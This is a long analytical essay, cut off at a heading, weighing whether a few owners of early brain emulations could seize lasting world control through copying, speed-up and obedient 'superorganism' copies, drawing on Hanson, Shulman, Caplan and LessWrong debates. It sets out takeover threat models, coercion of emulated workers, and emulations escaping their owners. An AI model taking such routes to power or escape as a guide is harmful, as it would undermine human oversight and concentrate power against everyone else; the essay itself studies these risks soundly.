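# Early brain emulations in selfish hands: how a small group could dominate the world without an intelligence explosion

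## Brain emulation, fast takeoff and the argument in outline

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation of a good engineer would also be a good engineer, and its owner could copy it like any other file and run it as fast as the hardware allowed.

Brain emulations could let a few people take lasting control of the world, even if every mind involved had only ordinary human ability. These people might own the first emulations, be the first emulations, or be rich enough to buy most of them. This differs from the best-known stories of AI catastrophe, in which a machine rapidly makes itself far cleverer than people.

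### Copying a mind without understanding it

Making an emulation would take three steps. The first is to scan the brain, recording its cells, the connections between them and the properties of each connection that affect how signals pass. The second is to turn the scan into a model, a set of equations that give each neuron's output from its inputs, with values specific to that brain. The third is to run the model on a computer, feeding it signals from real or simulated senses and sending its output to a robot, a simulated body or a keyboard.

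The equations describe neurons, and nobody needs to know why neurons wired that way can think and feel, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he cannot read if he gets every letter right. This is an advantage because nobody has a theory that explains it. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay on sudden AI takeoff, describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each, and mentions dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. Emulation instead requires solving problems of measurement and computing power, along with a good enough account of the single neuron.

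The same ignorance limits what an owner could do with a running emulation. Copying it or speeding it up would be easy, but making it much cleverer would mean redesigning something that nobody understands. A commenter on *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, Mass Driver's 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that it would be much harder to prove that a change to a scanned brain was an improvement than to prove it for a change to a program written as explicit algorithms. The commenter concluded that a scanned-brain AI would adapt orders of magnitude more slowly and be less dangerous. Another commenter observed that AI builders can get part of the way by copying nature, but only to about human level.

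Neither offered data, but the reasoning about intelligence is plausible. The step from "slower to adapt" to "less dangerous" is doubtful, because a million copies of a competent general staff would be dangerous even if none of them were superhuman.

### Explosion, takeoff and singleton

In an intelligence explosion, one system improves itself until it is far above human ability, in weeks or less. A program that is good at designing AI redesigns itself; the new version is a better designer, so the next redesign comes sooner and goes further. In online debate this is usually called "foom". Takeoff is the broader term for the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater capability, and a slow takeoff lasts years or decades. A singleton is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that no rival can challenge. It could be an AI, a government, or a committee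 of copies of one person. An intelligence explosion would be one way to get a singleton, and the emulation scenario is meant to be another.

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly debated whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly. Hanson began with a related question, whether a single team could ever get far enough ahead of everyone else to take over the world.

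Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself, uses each round of better tools to make the next, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson chose Douglas Engelbart as the real person who had come closest to such a plan. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build ever better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals. But the team never took over any industry, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky pointed to human brains, which did take over. He attributed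 the difference to how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further, and to the way early gains compound.

One engineer's team is weak evidence about brain emulation, and the comparison supports both sides. Building the first emulation would probably take thousands of small insights too, which suggests that other groups would be close behind. But a working emulation would have all the skills of a trained adult from the start, unlike a half-finished tool that its users must improve.

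Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. This list is more useful here because almost nothing in it requires a self-improving mind. The gap widens when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins help to win again, and when a resource is worth much more than what it takes to grab it. It narrows when rivals can learn each other's methods, share standards or buy inputs from one another, and when society steps in to stop a few from winning too much. Yudkowsky agreed with these factors and added some of his own.

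Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while success in farming and industry varied much less between competitors. He credited the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in farming and industry. It is hard to say how easily emulations would leak. A finished emulation is a file, so a thief who copies it has the whole emulation. But a file in a guarded data center may leak less than a new plow that any neighbor can see.

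Expert opinion has since moved away from the intelligence explosion. *Foom & Doom 1* still predicts one, but acknowledges that the vast majority of AI safety researchers disagree. It reports that they consider the classic story, in which a small team's system becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months and then wipes out humanity, somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". This is one dissenter's impression rather than a survey, though he had little reason to exaggerate his own isolation. He also describes a jump that needs no self-improvement. He guesses that a new kind of AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. Such a jump would pre-empt the emulation scenario just as surely as an intelligence explosion would.

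### How an explosion could fail to happen

Mass Driver's post asked what people should prepare for if AI never goes foom, without claiming that it won't. Mass Driver could think of three ways AI might fail to go foom over the next century or so. Humanity might destroy itself first. Hardware might hit a ceiling, so that the computing power a self-improving AI needs stays unaffordable for generations. Or software might hit a ceiling, where the AI understands its own code and can rewrite it, but no better code exists.

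Commenters challenged both ceilings. One compared the brain, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1,500 cubic centimeters, with a nanotech computer design that would perform about 10⁹ operations per second in a single cubic micron. The commenter gave the brain's figure as ten operations per second per cubic micron, but the numbers cited work out to a little under one, which makes the gap larger than claimed. On software, another commenter defended the ceiling, arguing that if the usual beliefs about computational complexity are right, there is no efficient general method for problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities, and that similar problems arise in circuit design. The reply was that a designer only has to solve the cases that arise in practice, which have regularities to exploit. The defender later conceded that this undermined the argument.

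The emulation scenario does not require either ceiling. Mass Driver said the list might not be exhaustive. Emulation suggests one addition, which is that brain scanning may work before anyone understands intelligence well enough to set off an explosion. A low ceiling on hardware would make the scenario less likely, since emulations need a great deal of cheap computing.

The post's claim that an AI stopped by hard limits could still be strong enough to dominate does carry over. Mass Driver illustrated it with numbers, expecting them to be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky had proposed that a safe AI's goal should be to work out what humanity would want on reflection and act on it. Suppose that this needs 10³⁶ operations per second, and that supercomputers run at 10²⁰. A machine that improved itself to 10²⁵ and then got stuck would be a hundred billion times too slow for that task,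 but it might still be able to seize every car, satellite and modern factory that can receive a signal.

Mass Driver thought several such machines were unlikely to hold one another in check for long, because there is less and less reason for a computing empire that absorbs its own suppliers to grow at the same pace as its rivals, and the first to reach a given size will probably grow faster than the rest. Absorbing suppliers gradually removes one of Hanson's restraints, the need to buy inputs from competitors. The reasoning applies as readily to a business run by emulations as to an AI, but Mass Driver supported it with neither a model nor a historical case.

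The post mentions emulations only once, as something a takeover would not need. The comments come closer to the scenario. Mass Driver had proposed a limited "shield AI" to suppress dangerous rivals, and one commenter objected that he hoped to become an AI himself. He was asked in reply how anyone could distinguish people who want to become AIs because it would be wonderful from people who want to take over the world for their own narrow ends. The danger in the emulation scenario comes from the second kind of person, but nobody in the exchange worked out how such a person could take over without first becoming superintelligent.

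Other parts of the argument had already been published. The 2008 debate includes a post by Hanson called "Emulations Go Foom" and two by Carl Shulman on brain emulation. In December 2010 another LessWrong thread, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, raised money for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI. Its opening post recommended a paper by Shulman on emulations and superorganisms as "particularly fascinating (and scary) reading". A superorganism here is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's goals. On 29 December a commenter in the same thread linked to Mass Driver's post.

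### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for worrying about emulations in selfish hands runs as follows.

1. Emulations, or workers equally easy to copy, arrive without an intelligence explosion.
2. A few people control the first ones.
3. Copying and speed give those people a large advantage over everyone else.
4. The advantage becomes lasting control before others catch up.
5. They use that control in ways that amount to a catastrophe.

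The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the total falls to about 3 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but an argument can be unlikely as a whole even when each step seems likely, which is a reason to examine the premises one at a time.

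The first premise is deliberately broad enough to cover any worker that an owner can copy at will. A trained AI that could do a skilled person's job would satisfy it without a brain scan. But such an AI might not have a human character, which would affect whether it obeyed its owner and what goals it would pursue if it did not.

The history in Hanson's posts shows why the third and fourth premises should be kept separate. Farming and industry were better ways of making a living, and farmers did displace hunters, but no single farm or factory owner ended up ruling the world, because others could learn the methods. Premise 4 holds only if something stops rivals from catching up, or if the leaders act before they do.

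Premise 5 is also a separate claim. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky complained that people confuse having a superior position with using it badly. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other can be quite friendly if it does not kill people or tell them what to do. A human ruler commanding a million copies could in principle be friendly too. The scenario therefore specifies a selfish actor, meaning a person or small group that uses power for its own ends and gives little weight to everyone else.

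How bad even that would be depends on the alternative. Under Mass Driver's post, one commenter preferred an AI that served the average of all human values to one that served any single person's. Another said that if people's present preferences were what counted, he would feel safer with one careful, educated individual as world dictator than with a worldwide direct democracy. The second view is eccentric, but a defender of premise 5 does need to say what the world would look like if the small group lost.

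"No rapid takeoff" can mean either that no mind gets much cleverer in a short time or that the economy does not suddenly start to grow much faster. The scenario assumes only the first. Suppose an owner starts with one emulated engineer and the number of running copies doubles every month. After ten months there are about a thousand engineers, and after twenty about a million, none of them cleverer than the person who was scanned. Output could grow very rapidly, as Hanson's economics of emulation predicts, without any superintelligence.

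Fast growth also does not by itself imply that a few people win. Hanson counted at most three times in history when a set of mutually improving tools substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Premises 2 to 4 are about who ends up with the economy's output, which is a separate question from how fast that output grows.

A further claim is that alignment research is still worth doing in this world. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, whoever those makers are. One commenter under Mass Driver's post thought that the absence of an explosion changes little, since an AI smart enough to take over the world is smart enough to make human life far better or to end it. That argument is about machines with the wrong goals, whereas the danger in the five premises comes from people who get exactly what they want. A reliable way to make copyable workers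 obey might help those people get it. So a reader could accept all five premises and prefer to fund work on law and politics, or reject most of them and still want to fund alignment research.

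## What an owner gains by copying and speeding up a mind

Premise 3 is that copying and speed would give the owners of early emulations a large advantage over everyone else. This advantage has several sources, which require different amounts of computing power. Storing an emulation, or restoring it from a saved file, takes almost none. Running a thousand emulations at once takes a thousand times as much as running one, so an owner with a brilliant emulation and only enough computing power to run one copy has a single brilliant employee.

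### Copying a trained worker

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, puts the cost of raising an American child at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, before any professional training. A copied emulation needs neither the upbringing nor the training. Hanson (2012), in the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, compared this to ordinary software, in that a firm can train one worker and then make as many copies as it likes, even millions.

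Copying an emulation is fast and exact, "provided computer hardware is available" (*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*). Sotala takes his hardware figures from a 2008 technical roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, who thought an emulation would most likely need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second to run at human speed, a ten-million-fold range. If the hardware for one emulation cost a million dollars, the roadmap's benchmark price, the hardware for a thousand copies would cost a billion.

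An owner short of money might try to steal computing power. Sotala estimates that a digital mind as good at hacking as the best malware writers could run 12,000 copies of itself on other people's machines. He assumes personal computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and a mind that needs only 10¹³ operations per second. The roadmap's figures imply that an emulation needs at least 100,000 times as many, so the same stolen network could run just one, at about an eighth of human speed. Early emulations would therefore favor people who can pay for data centers.

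### Running faster than biology

An owner can speed up an emulation by moving it to a faster computer, whereas a living brain is limited by its nerve fibers, which carry signals at 75 meters per second or less. In Freethought Blogs' *And everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), a biologist called this line of argument ludicrous. The biologist objected mainly to the scan, because every known method of fixing tissue that the writer was aware of alters its chemistry, and added that nobody could yet model even a nematode worm of 959 cells. These problems may mean that nobody ever builds an emulation, but they give no reason to think that a working one would be limited to human speed.

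A faster emulation needs more hardware, however. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, up to about ten million times human speed in the talk and about a million times in the book that followed, *The Age of Em* (2016). On that assumption, one worker at ten times human speed does the same amount of work as ten copies at normal speed and uses as much hardware. An owner who only wants more labor therefore gains nothing by speeding up workers instead of copying them, and Hanson calls it a myth that fast minds alone would greatly raise economic growth.

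Speed is worth paying for when one person has to do the steps in order, or when rivals are racing. Sotala points out that a mind only 10 percent faster than its equals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Speed also helps with management. Hanson gives the example of a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The 21 managers in the top three layers spend most of their time in meetings. One emulated manager running 21 times faster could do all 21 jobs and would need fewer meetings. For a small group that wants to run something large without sharing power, this management advantage could matter more than the extra labor.

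Fast minds have to be close together to talk without noticeable delay, because their signals can't travel faster than light. Hanson calculates that two emulations running at 16 times human speed can share a virtual meeting without noticing a delay if their computers are within about 1,000 kilometers of each other. At 256 times human speed the distance shrinks to 60 kilometers, and at 16 million times to one meter. Keeping emulations this close means packing a lot of hot hardware into expensive space. Hanson (1994) also conceded in *If Uploads Come First* that early emulations would have mostly human co-workers and would manage machinery that runs at human pace, so extreme speed might not repay its cost at first.

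Sotala also describes a "speed explosion", in which fast digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation even sooner. This would need no increase in intelligence. He adds that it would stop at some bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build the computers.

### Restoring a rested mind

People get tired and bored, and they sleep for a third of their lives. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how an owner could avoid these losses with emulations. The owner saves an emulation at regular intervals, finds the saved state in which it works best, and starts every short job from that state. When the copy finishes, the owner deletes it and runs another fresh copy on the same computer. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson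 estimates a saving of a factor of two or three.

In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander describes an emulated surgeon who performs five operations a day and does not need to remember yesterday's. The owner lets the surgeon sleep well once, saves the file, and restores it whenever the working copy starts to tire, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again. A file saved after a single vacation can be reused forever in the same way. In his talk, Hanson describes a plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of leisure, although the copies spend about 99 percent of their combined hours working.

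These methods are the owner's cheapest advantage because they get more work out of the same hardware. Hanson thinks storage would be cheap enough for emulations to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time. He also expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience. At a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, three centuries pass in less than four months, but the owner can then go back to a younger archived copy.

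The main drawback of deleting copies is that whatever they learned on the job is lost, so the method suits surgery better than running a long negotiation. It also requires copies who accept deletion.

### Choosing the best of many copies

An owner can educate many copies of the same mind and keep the best result. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, testing them, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, suggests that people could make hundreds of copies of themselves to try different approaches to a problem, then make many copies of the one that did best. Hanson adds that employers will want trainees whose results vary widely and workers whose results hardly vary.

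Training many copies and selecting the best takes a lot of hardware, and each extra trainee adds less than the last. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 10 trainees will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The standard deviation may be small, since the trainees start out identical. But the owner has to train them only once. Training 1,000 copies for a year uses a thousand years of computer time at human speed, and afterwards the owner can copy the best one as often as the hardware allows.

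Shulman would also try altering the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive.

Apart from these alterations, an owner gets more and faster minds, but not a better kind of mind. Sotala treats speed and numbers separately from the gains open to a mind that understands itself well enough to rewrite its own algorithms or add new faculties. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* observes that human working memory holds four or five items, while a digital mind could have room for far more. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would still have the working memory of the person who was scanned. If that person could not have solved some problem in a hundred lifetimes, a hundred fast copies will probably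 not solve it in a week.

Copies also share their original's blind spots. In 1994 Hanson admitted that a large family of copies might be at a disadvantage in trades that reward creativity. He thought standardized workers might do especially well in many other trades, such as contract law, partly because they could build a reputation. In *The Age of Em* he expects employers to put together teams of people who think differently, which an owner with only one scan cannot do.

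### A thousand specialists at ten times human speed

If an owner trained one emulated specialist for a year, made 1,000 copies, and ran each at ten times human speed, the copies would put in 10,000 working years, as they experience time, in one calendar year. An employer of humans would have to train 10,000 people to get as much work in that time.

The copies need as much hardware as 10,000 emulations running at human speed. The total cost is $10 billion if the hardware for each human-speed emulation costs $1 million, or $10 million if it costs $1,000. Whether this is a project for a government or a moderately rich individual depends almost entirely on that price.

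The benefit depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose that a fraction p of a project's duration is thinking and the rest is waiting for the physical world: concrete sets, cells divide, a ship crosses an ocean. If the thinkers run s times faster, the waiting still takes 1 − p of the original time and the thinking now takes p/s. The project gets shorter by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

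This has the same form as Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes in its original context of computer programs that benefit only partly from extra processors. With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the factor is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, so a ten-year project with eight years of thinking and two of waiting would take 2.8 years. At a thousand times human speed, it would take two years and about three days. No speed could bring it below two years, so the factor can never exceed 5.

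| Share of the project that is thinking | 10 times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

The advantage would therefore vary widely by task. Writing software, trading, planning a campaign and searching for legal loopholes are probably close to the bottom row. Developing a drug or a new weapon is probably nearer the top, because somebody has to make and test it.

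Amdahl's formula predicts how soon one project finishes, but an owner may care more about how many projects finish. Sotala cites Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, which noted that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that the part of the work that grows is the part they can divide among the processors. Likewise, an owner whose specialists are waiting for a test result can pause them at no cost and use the computers for another project. Total output then keeps growing with the number of copies until the laboratories and factories are full.

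Fast emulations may also spend less time waiting for physical work. Hanson's 1994 essay includes a design for a body 7 millimeters tall that could move about 260 times faster than ours, to match an equally fast mind. Karnofsky thinks it matters little that digital people lack human bodies, since they could in principle direct robots to mine, manufacture and build solar panels. That is plausible in the long run, but the first owner of emulations would have to start with other people's mines and factories, working at today's pace.

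### Hanson's argument about wages

Others may soon own emulations too. In a 1994 essay, Hanson considers what happens when anyone with the money can copy a willing emulation. He assumes that emulation arrives before anyone can program human-level AI, so human skill is still scarce and most wealth consists of people's ability to work.

In one thought experiment, an emulated contract lawyer does not care either way whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, who would start without her job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if the copy would find life worth living, which means that its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the money for its own brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying therefore continues, and competition among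 the lawyers pushes wages down to her minimum.

Only a few emulations have to reason this way, as long as there are too many of them to collude on wages. The wage for contract law soon falls to about the lowest that any one of these lawyers will accept, which is at least the cost of running a copy. There are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still practicing are copies of one woman. Copies can also borrow money to learn trades that no emulation knows yet, so the same thing happens in those trades, but more slowly.

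Hanson argued that ordinary people's skills would lose market value, but that total wealth, including land, company shares and the emulations' own skills, should still rise.

Falling wages would have both advantages and drawbacks for an owner who wanted to dominate. Suppose hardware and power for one emulated engineer cost $20,000 a year and firms will pay $200,000 for the work. If only one owner has such engineers, he makes $180,000 a year on each copy. Once rivals sell the same labor, the price drops toward $20,000 and the profit disappears. Hanson similarly argues in *The Age of Em* that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. An owner who uses the copies for his own plans does not care what their labor would sell for, but his rivals can hire similar labor just as cheaply.

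The profit lasts as long as the owner keeps its lead, or as long as sellers limit the number of copies. Hanson thought that some families of copies would limit their own numbers to keep prices up. Shulman argues that a superorganism could do this without help from the law, because its members share stable values and would not copy themselves to excess.

The 1994 essay also gives a reason to expect the first emulations to have a strong lead. If a scan costs far more than a copy, or if computers are so cheap that even the first emulations run very fast, the first few will gain experience and a track record before any competitors exist. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every job. Hanson concluded that delaying emulation would make this worse, because hardware would keep getting cheaper.

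### *The Age of Em* and the monthly doubling

Hanson returned to the subject 22 years later in a book, *The Age of Em*. He assumes that emulations are cheap and then applies standard results from economics and other fields, usually with competitive markets and little regulation. He also adds numbers to his earlier argument about wages. Once employers can choose among emulations of about 1,000 people and make about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. In his scenario, short-lived copies do most of the work, and the era lasts only a year or two of calendar time.

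Hanson claims that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold. Alexander admires the book but thinks Hanson overstates how accurate such forecasts have been. One of Hanson's examples of a good forecaster is an engineer who made 28 predictions in 1900, and Alexander judged only eight of them even somewhat correct.

The book's most disputed claim is that the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, might double every few weeks. Hanson argues that growth is held back today because factories can produce machines quickly but cannot produce people, and a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a worker with 500. In a common textbook model, output is Y = KᵃL¹⁻ᵃ, where K is machines and other capital and L is labor. If a is one third, doubling K alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both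 K and L doubles it. When factories can build computers that do the workers' thinking, K and L can grow at the same rate, and the economy doubles as fast as factories can reproduce themselves.

Hanson estimates that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machinery equivalent to their own. One 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days, and if the other half took ten times as long, it could copy itself in about five weeks. Hanson also extrapolates from the jumps in economic growth rates when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. He settles on a doubling time of one month, which would multiply the economy by about 4,000 in a year.

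Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, called this the book's "single craziest claim". On Econlib (2016) he gave emulations a 1 percent chance of emerging within a century, and said that even if they do, one in a million would be generous odds for a monthly doubling. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning could delay construction, and natural resources and good locations could run short. In his original Econlib review, he wrote that if emulations are bad at any crucial task, humans will have to do it at their usual slow pace.

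Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have used the same argument to rule out farming and industry, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan replied that obstacles multiply as growth speeds up, so the economy would have to overcome them faster and faster. He also said Hanson was applying growth theory to a situation it was not designed for.

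Neither Hanson nor Caplan has much evidence. Hanson's historical trend consists of two jumps, and Caplan relies heavily on the rule that fantastic claims are almost always false. In the textbook model, if a tenth of the weight goes to something factories cannot make, such as land, doubling everything else raises output by 87 percent instead of 100. That slows growth gradually but does not prevent a boom. Caplan's argument requires inputs that nothing else can replace, so that one missing mineral or permit holds up all the rest. Such inputs are common over a few weeks but much rarer over a decade, so it looks doubtful that output could double every month, and much less doubtful that it could double every year or two.

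A reader of Caplan's review asked what the emulations would be producing so much of. Hanson replied that they would mostly produce the computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications they need to exist. For someone who wants power, more computers may be the most useful product, because they can run more workers.

Caplan also objected that Hanson treats emulations as ordinary people, whereas employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He then checked five random pages of the book and judged them 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson went through Caplan's specific points and put the figure at 63 percent, half of it because Caplan took "robot-like" very literally. If Caplan is right about who gets copied, Hanson's picture of emulated society is less accurate, but the owner is better off.

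Premise 3 could also hold even if Caplan is right about growth. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, he interprets "much faster" growth as a few extra percentage points a year, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. The owner of 1,000 tireless specialists would still have them for the price of the hardware, while competitors without emulations had to recruit and train people. But the owner would find it much harder to expand that staff greatly within months. At twice today's growth rate, the economy would take seven or eight years to double, which would give a rich rival time to scan an engineer of his own.

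## Who would control the first emulations, and whether copies would obey

A thousand tireless specialists help only the person they work for, so it matters who controls them. Premise 2 is that a few people control the first emulations, and "controlled by a selfish actor" covers four situations. Someone might own emulations of other people, have himself scanned and copied, or head a company or state that holds the scans and the computers. Or the emulations might escape and act for themselves.

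### Four kinds of control

An owner of other people's emulations can pause, copy or delete them, and control what they see when they wake. Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves in effect. He thinks people would feel little sympathy for software, so the law would not protect it. The first owners could pick docile people to copy, make a few dozen copies, and give them life-or-death incentives to show what they can do. They could then threaten every later copy with horrible pain for falling short of that performance. Caplan sees little reason to fear organized rebellion among workers chosen for docility.

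He was answering *The Future of Slavery*, in which Hanson reviewed research on past slavery. Owners relied on pain and close control for work such as rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. Where the work was complex, or a slave could easily sabotage it or escape, they more often left him some discretion and let him keep part of his earnings. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex work, for which fear is a poor motive. But he grants that emulations would be easier to monitor and to keep from escaping, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector. A commenter on his post suggested raising one emulation under harsh punishment, copying it, and only pretending that the punishment will continue.

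Hanson's argument is about efficiency, and an owner who wants power may accept lower output. Sabotage would be harder to tolerate. Frightened clerks may still do useful work, but a security engineer who is equally frightened knows how to free the other emulations. This kind of control would probably fail first among the most skilled workers, unless the authorities had already cut off the owner's electricity.

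If a person has himself copied, there may be no original left for the copies to obey, because Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. The law might then treat him as dead and give his computers to his heirs. If he survives the scan, he has power as long as he controls access to the computers and the copies accept him as their head. A quarrel among the copies could end the arrangement, and so could whoever supplies the hardware.

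A company or state would most likely control the first emulations, because making and running them would require expensive scanning and large data centers. Its directors or ministers would formally be in charge, but the engineers who could copy the files and stop the machines would also have power. A selfish actor would have to take control of the organization before he could use its emulations, and a court order, a rival faction or one engineer with a conscience might stop him. These obstacles would be smaller if he could replace the engineers with copies of a single loyal one.

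If a thief takes an emulation's file, the thief becomes a new owner. An emulation that escapes alone would hold any power itself, but it would still need somewhere to run. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners of processors can keep others from using them, and much more likely to destabilize world politics if processor time is easy to steal. Early emulations would need so much hardware that the first to escape would be in hiding and have little power. Escape matters more as a threat to the owner, because a rival who obtains the file has the same worker.

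A few organizations would quite likely control the first emulations. Control by a few individuals is less likely, because many others in those organizations could refuse to cooperate.

### Why rulers need so many people

A ruler depends on thousands of people to collect taxes, guard borders and arrest his opponents, and any of them can refuse, leak information, work slowly or change sides. He has to pay, persuade or frighten them, and avoid giving orders that too many would disobey. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but the troops they were counting on did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

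Copies would remove this check only if they were willing to obey. The ruler would then no longer need human soldiers, who might refuse to attack a crowd that included their relatives. An army of a million unwilling emulations could mutiny like any other army, and faster.

A commenter on a 2025 forum post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, argued that modern democracies are stable partly because the people could overthrow the government. Emulations on private servers could not, so the commenter did not expect governments to keep defending their rights. The commenter thought the same reasoning would apply to everyone if governments had armies of autonomous drones. The post's author found these guesses plausible but doubted that anyone could predict the result. The commenter replied that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that emulation allows bigger differences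 than ever before.

This check would weaken gradually. People would still run power stations, ports and chip factories, and a strike there could stop a data center. But a ruler would need to keep far fewer people happy, and he could replace them over time.

### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Shulman's 2010 paper gives the main argument that some copies would obey willingly and would outcompete other emulations. They would form a superorganism, a group of copies that put the group's interests ahead of their own. The group could replace tired copies with saved, rested versions and delete copies that failed their training, and no member would object. Ordinary emulations might prefer to escape rather than be replaced or deleted.

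Shulman gives several reasons why a person might accept deletion. Some people think that what matters in survival is that somebody continues their memories and character, a view he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. To them, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's file is no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and slightly fewer that he dies. But the traveler in that case has a replacement, while a worker facing deletion may have only "siblings" copied from the same ancestor. Other people would die for a cause whatever they thought about identity. A soldier willing to give her life for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies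 carried on her projects.

Loyalty could also come from self-interest. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to become B and C. She cares about both equally, so she does best if B and C care equally about each other. This gives her a reason to train that attitude into them beforehand.

An owner or a group could then check the motives of every copy by testing only some of them, because all copies of a saved file start with the same motives. Testers could put these copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly as it runs. Experience might later change a copy's values, so the owner or group could replace each copy after a limited time with a fresh one from the tested file. Employers of ordinary humans can't do any of this, even though an applicant may lie in an interview or change after being hired.

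Shulman argues that once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, a modest earnings advantage is enough for one lineage of emulations to displace the others. As an illustration, suppose an ordinary emulation earns $1.00 for each dollar it spends on computing, while a lineage willing to be deleted and restored earns $1.20. That lineage can keep making copies until the price of the same computing has risen by almost a fifth, and ordinary emulations can then no longer pay for the hardware they run on.

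A country could forbid all this, but Shulman argues that if economies double every few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms would soon outgrow it and might then disarm it. He also imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whichever strikes first destroys the other but loses 90 percent of its own population in retaliation. A superorganism would be far more willing to attack than a population of self-concerned individuals, who would each face a 90 percent chance of death, because it could replace its deleted copies once the spoils of war had paid for new hardware. Shulman thinks only a singleton could control this competition and prevent superorganisms from becoming the majority.

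He draws two opposing conclusions. The first is that the danger to human values grows, because a singleton with bad values becomes easier to build. A government could copy a tested emulation billions of times to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy that all think alike, with as many as one copy to watch each of the other residents. It could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

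Shulman also concludes that emulations would make world coordination easier. Two states that distrust each other could inspect each other's territory with joint teams that include copies from each side's trusted lineage. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. They could send only short, public messages, and each could raise the alarm independently. Regularly resetting them to a saved state would keep them from carrying military secrets home. Extending such agreements could produce a singleton by consent. Shulman sees good reason to want one, because unrestrained competition might force everyone to adopt changes that make emulations more productive but risk insanity or altered values. He recommends carefully choosing and training the early emulations to be benevolent.

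### Hanson's reply

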